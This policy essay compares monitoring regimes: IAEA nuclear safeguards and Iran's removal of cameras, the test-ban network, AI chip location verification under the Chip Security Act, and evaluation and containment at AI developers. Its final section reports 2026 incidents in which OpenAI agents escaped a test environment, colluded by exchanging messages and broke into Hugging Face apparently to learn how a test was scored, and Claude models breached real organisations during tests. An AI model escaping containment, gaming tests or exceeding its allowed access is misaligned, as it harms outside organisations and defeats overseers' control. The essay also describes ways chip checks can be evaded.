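The cameras and seals in a nuclear plant help foreign inspectors find out whether the host state is secretly taking uranium or plutonium for weapons. Monitoring is their only purpose, unlike a ballast water system, which cleans water and has to be checked by someone else. Because a nuclear plant never leaves the country, its inspectors depend on the host state to let them in, while a port inspector can wait for a ship to arrive.

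The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out these checks, called safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In October 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the past year, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. That averages about ten days per location, so equipment has to cover much of the rest of the year.

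### How the equipment reveals tampering

The IAEA has counted more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at the world's nuclear facilities. Cameras record operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. They need to take pictures often enough that nobody can move material between one picture and the next. If removing a container takes 20 minutes and the camera takes a picture every five, at least four pictures will show the work.

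A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them from doing so. Nuclear Engineering International describes the agency's new seal, which is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has a unique pattern etched into its surface so that nobody can swap it for a copy. Inspectors can check the pattern on site with a special lens and light, whereas they had to send the older metal seals back to Vienna for checking.

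Inspectors can check a random sample of seals instead of every one. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers, and a state would have to open five to collect enough material for one weapon. An inspector who checks 20 seals has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five broken seals. Checking 45 raises the chance to 95 per cent.

A host could also secretly interfere with a camera, for example by feeding in old pictures of a quiet room. To prevent this, the IAEA puts its cameras in containers that show if they have been opened. Each picture can carry a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the picture, and encryption keeps outsiders from viewing it. Long-lasting batteries keep the camera running if the power fails. None of these measures can stop a host from ordering the camera's removal.

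Some IAEA cameras send their pictures to Vienna in real time, and others store them until an inspector arrives. An older count in the agency's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* lists 1,250 cameras in 33 countries, about 420 of them with a remote connection. If a camera has no connection, the agency may not discover tampering until its next visit.

### Who chooses, owns and pays for it

The IAEA normally uses equipment that it has tested and approved itself, but it needs the host's agreement to install it. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) sets out the terms of one safeguards agreement, under which the agency may install its own surveillance equipment and apply its own seals if the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed technical annex, provide for this. The host can therefore negotiate where the cameras go but cannot substitute weaker ones.

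Under the standard agreement for IAEA members, each side pays for its own duties. The agency buys its equipment from a budget that all members fund, and the host pays for keeping its accounts and receiving inspectors. The agency reimburses the host for unusually expensive requests if it agreed to do so beforehand.

The price of the equipment therefore adds little to the host's cost *C* in the earlier compliance condition, much as the Multilateral Fund reduced *C* for factories. The information the equipment reveals adds more. A plant operator may want to protect commercial secrets, and a government may worry that a foreign army will learn where its uranium is.

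The IAEA's model agreement is meant to limit how much sensitive information a state has to reveal. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its work. If a state considers part of a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine the design documents on the state's premises instead of taking them away.

### Design information before a plant operates

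Inspectors need to know where material enters and leaves a plant before they can decide where to put cameras. Under the original rule, known as Code 3.1, a state normally had to supply the plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. By then the builders may have poured the concrete, leaving no good place for a sensor.

The modified rule requires design information as soon as the government decides to build the plant or authorises its construction. For a plant that takes six years to build, the IAEA would have about six years to prepare instead of six months. Inspectors can then visit during construction and compare the building with the drawings while the pipes are still visible. Early planning can take significant state resources, but it reduces the need for retrofits and makes remote data links easier to include (Whitlock, 2024).

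Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran has announced several new reactors without giving the agency early designs for them. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of Iran's newest declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had agreed to let inspectors visit it in June 2025, but Israel attacked before they could.

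### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, runs the treaty's International Monitoring System. The network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
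|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Vibrations in the ground, reported continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Vibrations in the ground, reported on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

Host states own and operate the monitoring stations, but the CTBTO's technical secretariat has authority over the network and helps set up the stations. Hosts send the data to a centre in Vienna, which processes the data and shares them with all participating states. Member states' contributions pay for building and running most stations. For auxiliary seismic stations, many of which existed before the treaty, the host usually pays the running costs and the CTBTO pays for sending the data.

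The CTBTO certifies a station once it meets the technical requirements. By 30 June 2025, hosts had installed 301 stations, and the CTBTO had certified 292 of them (CTBTO, 2025). That November, the certified total, including laboratories, reached 307 of 337 facilities, or 91 per cent (Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*). With the network almost complete, the CTBTO has made maintaining it over the long term a central concern (CTBTO, 2026).

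The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The network operates anyway, since the states that signed the treaty pay for it and most hosts cooperate. According to NORSAR's *About the Treaty*, the Norwegian operator already monitors in compliance with the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts no stations. Stations in other countries can record the vibrations from an underground explosion, but cameras can monitor an enrichment plant only if they are installed inside it.

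Having more stations than it needs protects the network when hosts switch some off, but less so for small explosions. Suppose, for illustration, that ten stations are near enough to record an explosion, each has a 70 per cent chance of doing so, and analysts need three recordings to locate it. If the chances are independent, the network has a 99.8 per cent chance of locating the explosion, and still has a 98.9 per cent chance if two hosts switch off their stations. For a smaller explosion that each station has a 30 per cent chance of recording, losing two stations lowers the network's chance from 62 to 45 per cent. In April 2026, Rudaw quoted the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, as saying that more work was needed to build confidence that the network would detect any test.

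A host state can stop sending data from the monitoring stations on its territory. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's strongest means of resolving suspicions is an on-site inspection, which requires 30 votes on the 51-member Executive Council, but that council will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

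### Iran removes the cameras

In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal allowed the IAEA to carry out additional monitoring, including with cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Ordinary safeguards do not routinely cover these workshops because the workshops contain no nuclear material. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later stopped observing many of its terms.

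From February 2021, Iran let the additional cameras keep running but withheld their recordings from the IAEA. The agency hoped to use the stored data later to restore what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to material or equipment (IAEA (2022)). In April 2022 an Iranian envoy said the recordings would stay in Iran until it returned to full compliance with the deal, according to Press TV (2022), an Iranian state broadcaster.

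On 8 June 2022, the day the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to cooperate, Iran asked the agency to remove monitoring equipment. Within three days inspectors had taken down 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant (IAEA (2022)). They stored everything in Iran under agency seals. About 40 other cameras, which Iran had to accept under its basic safeguards agreement, stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

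Inspectors cannot easily fill a gap in the monitoring record. Suppose they have counted 1,000 centrifuge rotors in Iran, the workshop can make 20 a week, and the camera is off for 12 weeks. Iran may then have anywhere from 1,000 to 1,240 rotors. A new camera will record later production but cannot narrow that range. Counting the rotors Iran shows to inspectors will not establish the total either, because Iran may have hidden some.

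An earlier monitoring gap lasted from June 2021 to January 2022 at a workshop in Karaj. The IAEA warned that, even if Iran handed over all its records and the recovered data proved accurate, "considerable challenges would remain" (quoted in The Cipher Brief, 2022).

### Access since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States did the same on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

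| Date | What inspectors could reach |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Nothing |
| November 2025 | Many of the undamaged facilities, none of the bombed ones |
| March 2026, after new American and Israeli attacks | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Bushehr nuclear power plant |
| September and October 2026 | Bushehr nuclear power plant |

Bushehr accounts for three of Iran's 22 declared facilities because the IAEA counts each unit separately. Iran helped arrange the delivery of equipment to monitor the movement of the plant's spent fuel. It probably has more to gain from inspections there than at its other facilities, because the plant runs on Russian fuel and is of little direct use for making weapons.

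The IAEA still has a good record of the uranium Iran held before the attacks. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, and it had verified all but 8 kg of that itself. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The IAEA considers 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium roughly enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further.

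No equipment can show where all of this uranium is now. In early 2026, satellite pictures showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles carried. If inspectors return and find a seal intact, they will know that nobody has opened that container. A broken seal would mean that someone had opened the container or that the bombing had damaged it, but wouldn't show where the uranium went.

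In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA says that it cannot rule out diversion, but it does not find that Iran has diverted anything. Tabnak published a Persian version, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran argues that attacks and continuing threats make normal inspections impossible. The argument has some merit, since a list of surviving uranium stores could help an attacker, and the IAEA itself calls the situation unprecedented. But the attacks do not explain why Iran also refuses access to most of its undamaged facilities. On 15 November, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not visit the bombed sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

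### What followed refusal

The IAEA cannot punish a state. Its board can report non-compliance to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member uses its veto. The board put off reporting Iran three times before voting to do so on 9 September 2026 (ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Two of the three opponents, Russia and China, hold a veto at the Council.

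UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had already returned in September 2025. To prevent a veto from blocking their return, the deal restored them automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China rejected the return as invalid, and Iran did not restore full access.

Negotiation has not worked so far either. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran might dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but three weeks later Donald Trump declared it over.

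| | IAEA safeguards | Test-ban network |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | IAEA for its equipment, host for its own duties | Mostly member states jointly; hosts run auxiliary seismic stations |
| Who holds the data | IAEA, unless the host withholds recordings | CTBTO, which shares them with participating states |
| What follows refusal | A report to the Security Council, after which a veto can block action | Other stations fill part of the gap; no on-site inspections yet |

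In both systems, central funding removes one reason for a host to refuse, but it cannot compel a host that wants to stop. The test-ban network is less vulnerable to a host's withdrawal, mainly because it can operate without any one host. It also sends data abroad promptly, so a host cannot take back what other governments have already received. Iran, by contrast, could keep more than a year of camera recordings.

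### How much warning is enough

When inspectors have a live data link or visit regularly, monitoring equipment can make it very hard for a host to interfere undetected. The equipment cannot stop the host from cutting the link or barring the inspectors, but either step is itself a warning, although it does not prove that the host is making a weapon.

The value of a warning depends on how quickly other states act on it. They can act in time only if

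detection time + response time < time the host needs to make a weapon.

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within about a month. If a state with a large stock of it needs three months to make a weapon, other governments would have about two months to respond, and better cameras could give them at most one more. The IAEA's board took 15 months to report Iran after finding it in breach.

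Limits on what the host may possess can give other states more time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and limited its stock of enriched uranium, so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one weapon. If the attempt were detected after a month, other states would have 11 months to respond. Israel and the United States responded much faster than that in June 2025, but their attacks ended the inspections from which they had learned how much uranium Iran had.

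## Mandated security hardware on AI chips

AI chips are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres use to train and run AI models. Their owners can sell them and ship them abroad within days, whereas cameras in a nuclear plant stay where inspectors put them. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes how smugglers evade these restrictions. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

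The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would require exporters to use some method of detecting when chips are diverted. Most of the proposed methods rely on features that recent chips already have, so compliance would often require a software update rather than new hardware.

### What a mandate could require

A regulator could ask for evidence of where a chip is, whether anyone has tampered with it, or what it is computing. Location verification provides evidence of where the chip is. Attestation can reveal tampering. The chip signs a description of its firmware and settings with a secret key stored inside it, and a server compares that description with the approved version. A mismatch suggests that someone has altered the chip.

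Workload verification would show what a chip is being used for, such as training a large AI model or answering customers' questions with an existing one. Firmware attestation cannot show this, because the same genuine firmware can run a weather forecast or a weapons simulation.

| Method | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Demonstrated; in commercial use with cooperative operators |
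| Attestation | Firmware and settings match the approved version | In commercial use on the newest chips |
| Hardware fingerprints | The chip's identity, without relying on a stored key | Small-scale tests |
| Workload verification | What the chip is computing | Proposal |

### Locating a chip with a timed signal

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged delay-based checks the most promising way to locate a chip. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

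300 × *t* / 2 km.

Because no signal travels faster than light, a 10-millisecond round trip places the chip within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, because a round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. A slow reply is only a reason to investigate, since the cause may be a busy network.

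The limit is looser in practice because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond and cables rarely run straight. Suppose a chip is 100 km from the server and the cable between them is 150 km long. The signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to go there and back, which proves only that the chip is within 225 km. If the chip needs another two milliseconds to sign its reply, the limit grows to 525 km. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a single server there could not show that the chip is outside China. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

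Supporters of the Act quote better accuracy than this. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, gives about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles with a dozen or more servers. Researchers at Georgetown University put it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). These figures are for estimates of a chip's position, probably based on typical network speeds. An operator could distort such an estimate by adding delays. The speed-of-light limit is less precise, but it holds even if the operator tries to cheat.

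In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that operators can route location signals through proxy servers. If a chip approved for Malaysia were smuggled to Shanghai, a proxy in Malaysia would defeat a check of the chip's internet address, but not a check that times the chip's signed reply, because the proxy cannot sign the reply itself and forwarding the request to Shanghai takes too long.

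Location checks that rely on a chip's cryptographic key fail if a smuggler can copy the key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. A computer in Malaysia could then answer location checks for a chip in China. The two propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. The tests do not show how well fingerprinting would work on a million chips whose owners were trying to fool it.

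### What is already in use

Developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, a widely used older model from NVIDIA, the leading chipmaker. In 2025 NVIDIA introduced its own monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence. It uses attestation data and network delays to estimate which country a chip is in, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

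Operators who use NVIDIA's monitoring service install a small program that sends the company data on each chip's temperature, power use and errors. The service also checks each chip's integrity, a process called attestation, daily or on demand. It is free, but NVIDIA supports attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on Hopper, which includes the H100. A rule that depended on this service would miss many of the chips already abroad.

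The service was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will keep inspecting customers' sites. The company has not given a start date or said what will happen to a customer that refuses. NVIDIA's experience with the service so far comes mostly from operators who volunteered, so it is weak evidence of how well the service would catch smugglers.

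### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original wording, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. A marked-up draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended that deadline to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

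*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later version offered as an amendment to the House defence bill, is more flexible than the original in several ways.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Timed signals, site audits, attestations by a trusted company, or other methods the department accepts |
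| Reporting | Licence holders must promptly report credible information about diversion or tampering | The rule may require a report when a method fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Later requirements | Department must impose those it finds appropriate | Department may impose them |
| Workload verification | Included in a study | Not mentioned |

The June text covers chips and computers in certain export control categories if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors, most network switches, and chips inside the United States. It does not require any method that involves physical changes to hardware.

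The department would have to report to Congress after 210 days, propose a rule after 270 and issue the final rule within a year. It would then assess possible improvements within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. It could require an improvement up to two years after the assessment that recommended it, so the first required improvement might not apply until four years after enactment.

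In July 2026 the managers of the Senate defence bill included the Act in their main amendment, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The House-passed defence bill had no comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Negotiators therefore had to decide whether to keep the Act in the final bill.

Negotiators have apparently agreed to keep the Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed approved it on 3 December 2026. Her unnamed sources said that negotiators had made minimal changes. As of 4 December, they had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill. The June wording is therefore a good guide to what the law may require, but the details could change.

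### New chips and installed chips

Under the June text, the duty begins when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The duty does not cover a chip already in a Malaysian data centre until its owner sells or moves it. Like a shipping rule that applies only to new ships, this gives buyers a reason to stock up before the deadline.

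Suppose foreign data centres hold a million chips when the rule takes effect, retire 200,000 of these a year and import 500,000 new ones a year. After two years they would have 600,000 old chips and a million new ones, so the rule would still not cover 37.5 per cent of their chips.

Governments could close this gap more easily than they could on ships. Owners can install software without a dry dock, so the shortage of workshop capacity that delayed ballast water systems hardly matters. The obstacles are chips that don't support attestation and owners who refuse to cooperate.

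The timetable could also leave exporters too little time to prepare. If the Commerce Department uses all the time it is allowed, it will publish the final rule on the day exporters must comply, only 95 days after the proposed rule. Congress reduced the risk that exporters will not be ready by limiting the department to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, whereas the ballast water convention relied on manufacturers to invent equipment in time. If a deadline still slips, the cause is more likely to be late rule-making than a shortage of equipment.

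### Approval and inspection

The Commerce Department would decide which methods are acceptable, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The June text does not require an independent laboratory to test them first. NVIDIA designs the chips, supplies the monitoring software and runs the server that decides whether a chip passes. It has good technical reasons to do all three, but it also wants to keep selling to the customers it is checking. The Act would also let an American company comply by periodically stating that all its chips are accounted for, provided the department is satisfied that the company keeps them under secure control.

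A useful approval test would let specialists try to defeat the method. They could try to extract keys. They could also move some chips to another country without telling the company that runs the checks, then record how many of those chips the company missed. Such a test would resemble the unannounced repeat measurements of pollution in Gujarat.

The test should also count false alarms. If a system checks a million chips a day and wrongly fails one in a thousand, it produces 1,000 false alarms daily. Requiring three failures in a row would remove nearly all of them if the failures were independent, but a broken cable can make thousands of chips fail the check together for a week. The June text therefore requires the department to allow reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before a report is due.

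An inspector at a data centre could choose serial numbers from the export records and ask each of those chips to sign a random number. If an operator has diverted 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The signatures would also stop the operator from passing off an empty case as a working GPU or showing the same chip twice, tricks that an inspector who only counted servers could miss.

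American inspectors would need access to foreign data centres, which rival states are unlikely to grant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, also has few inspectors. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the Act, says BIS cannot keep up with smuggling at its current scale. BIS could use remote checks to choose which sites to visit.

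Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip, because a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Singapore without moving any hardware. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November 2026 with a rule requiring licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

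### Losing the right to buy chips

Violating the Act would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the government can revoke export licences and impose fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. These penalties are less likely to deter a company that does not expect to stay in business.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips for $30 million and can sell them in China for $15 million more. The threat of losing access to future chips deters an established cloud provider that expects to earn $100 million from them, as long as its chance of being caught is above 15 per cent. A shell company has no future purchases to lose and no assets to pay a fine, so better detection alone will not deter it. A seller could ask for a deposit, but with a 50 per cent chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed the $30 million price of the chips.

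Location checks can still make shell companies less useful. If the chips have to report from a named data centre for several years, a company that exists only on paper can't disappear unnoticed after a few weeks. But chips diverted to China would keep working, because the Act does not require a way to switch them off.

Barring NVIDIA itself from exporting would be a much larger but much less credible penalty, because the US government wants other countries to use American chips. The June text also lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Officials are more likely to refuse exports to particular customers, just as ports usually detain individual ships.

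Restrictions may also cover whole countries. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. NVIDIA also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to all of these countries except Brazil, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. By then, reporters had traced servers in a Shanghai data centre to a shipment for a Malaysian customer. Loss of supply is therefore a credible threat, but restricting a whole country also hurts its honest buyers, much as downgrading a country's aviation safety rating hurts its well-run airlines.

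Such buyers may respond better to the prospect of easier exports. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the licence rule risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. The June text asks the department to recommend ways to relax export controls for chips that carry security mechanisms.

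### The dispute over smuggling, cost and security

Supporters of the Act point to the scale of smuggling. The Financial Times found that about $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months of 2025. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips there, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, which is hard to maintain after these cases. But charges do not prove that smuggling took place, and nobody has a reliable figure for the total.

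The Act would not stop every route by which Chinese companies obtain chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Those chips came straight from the factory, and the Act's June text exempts companies that make chips without designing them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location verification is feasible, requiring a firmware update and fewer than 500 landmark servers. If each server cost $20,000 a year, 500 would cost $10 million a year, or $10 per chip across a million chips. NVIDIA's decision to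 require its own tracking tool weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show whether a determined smuggler could defeat the tool.

Administrative delays could cost more than the technology. If a licence review idles a chip that would have earned $2 an hour, the owner loses $1,440 a month. Hoefer objects that lawful companies would pay to comply while sophisticated smugglers avoided the expense. Supporters answer that reliable location data could make officials more willing to approve sales to countries such as Malaysia. The Act does not guarantee this, since it only requires the department to make recommendations.

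The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a timed signal gives nobody hidden access, and that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The second claim overstates the protection, because the June text provides only that nothing in the Act directs the department to require kill switches.

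NVIDIA has published the code of its monitoring program so that customers can inspect it, and says the program cannot change their settings. Publishing the code makes a hidden control in it less likely. The collected data still need protection, because the department could keep a record of the location and user of every covered chip abroad, which would be valuable to a spy. An exporter worried about monitoring software could use site audits instead, but these cost more per visit and leave gaps between visits.

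In Townhall, a former congressman raises the risk of lost sales by comparing the Act and two related bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

The satellite case shows that buyers may avoid a supplier whose government attaches too many conditions, but it is a better argument against restricting who may buy chips than against checking where they end up. Huawei's sales in China are also little evidence of whether tracking would drive away customers elsewhere, because American controls already keep NVIDIA's best chips out of China. Some companies have written to Congress to support the Act and reject the claim that it would reduce American sales.

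China's cybersecurity agency has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. NVIDIA replied that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken security. That may not reassure Chinese buyers, who can accept that a program is technically safe and still not want it to report to an American company.

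Few lawful sales are now at stake in China. In January 2026 the United States eased its licensing policy for exports of the H200, an older and weaker chip than the Blackwells, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But by late November, NVIDIA said it had stopped selling H200s in China. China's complaint could matter more if it persuaded buyers in other countries that American chips were spying on them.

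### Who gains and who pays

Chip designers and data centre operators would pay for the software, staff and reports, and would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers. Unlike tanker owners with segregated ballast tanks, they would get something in return, such as a better inventory of their chips and perhaps faster licences. The American government could better enforce its export controls, while smugglers and their Chinese customers would lose.

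The shipping and ozone rules protect things that all countries share, while export controls that keep chips out of China are meant to give the United States and its allies an advantage over China. China therefore has a strong incentive to evade the controls and develop its own chips. IST adds that the United States has not settled what export controls are ultimately meant to achieve, which makes it hard to judge whether a chip mandate is working.

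A safety rule would need information beyond where chips are, because a developer in California could train a dangerous model on chips that are where they should be. The June text does not cover those chips. Regulators would also need to know which chips were working together and what they were computing. Workload verification might eventually help with this, but Huizenga's text no longer includes a requirement to study it.

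## Mandated evaluation and containment infrastructure at AI developers

A chip's location doesn't reveal what the AI model running on it can do. Someone has to test the model to find out, and the most capable models run on computers that their developers control. For outsiders to do this testing, developers have to admit them and their equipment, much as a nuclear plant has to accept the IAEA's cameras.

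The equipment also must contain the model. Some tests measure whether a model can break into computers, so the tester gives it the means to try. In 2026 several models under test broke into the systems of real organisations.

### The equipment

**Evaluation infrastructure** has four main parts.

| Equipment | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Lets a model run programs and use tools without reaching real systems | Developers run their own; the European Commission is building some |
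| Activity log outside the developer's sole control | Keeps a record of the model's actions that the developer cannot secretly alter | No rule described below requires one |
| Secure workspace and model access | Lets outsiders study confidential models and records | Anthropic provides this to one evaluator |
| Reserved computing capacity | Lets evaluators run tests without waiting for the developer to spare chips | No rule described below requires it |

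The most developed example of a workspace is the one Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

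There seem to be no public cost figures for test environments, outside logs or reserved computing. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but AI safety covers far more than test equipment. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives a state agency's estimate that a register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill and covers only administration.

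A rough calculation suggests that computing capacity for tests is affordable. If an evaluation uses 500 chips for two weeks at $2 an hour each, it costs

500 × 336 hours × $2 = $336,000.

Reserving the same 500 chips all year would cost about $8.8 million, or 1.8 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. Several evaluators could share the reserved chips, and the developer could use them between tests.

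As with nuclear inspections, a developer may lose more by revealing information to evaluators than by paying for the equipment. Reuters' sources describe repeated disputes that arise because the facts evaluators need to judge a model's risks can also be valuable trade secrets.

### Containment that failed in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes them as looking for test answers. METR, which investigated the incident, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

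On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security, the test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the faulty tests dated back to April.

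Anthropic and OpenAI both had test environments, so an inspector who checked only whether one existed would have passed both companies, much as port inspectors passed ships whose ballast water was over the limit. The Anthropic case is the clearer evidence of misconfiguration. At OpenAI, the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, so stronger barriers might have been necessary even if everyone had followed the setup instructions.

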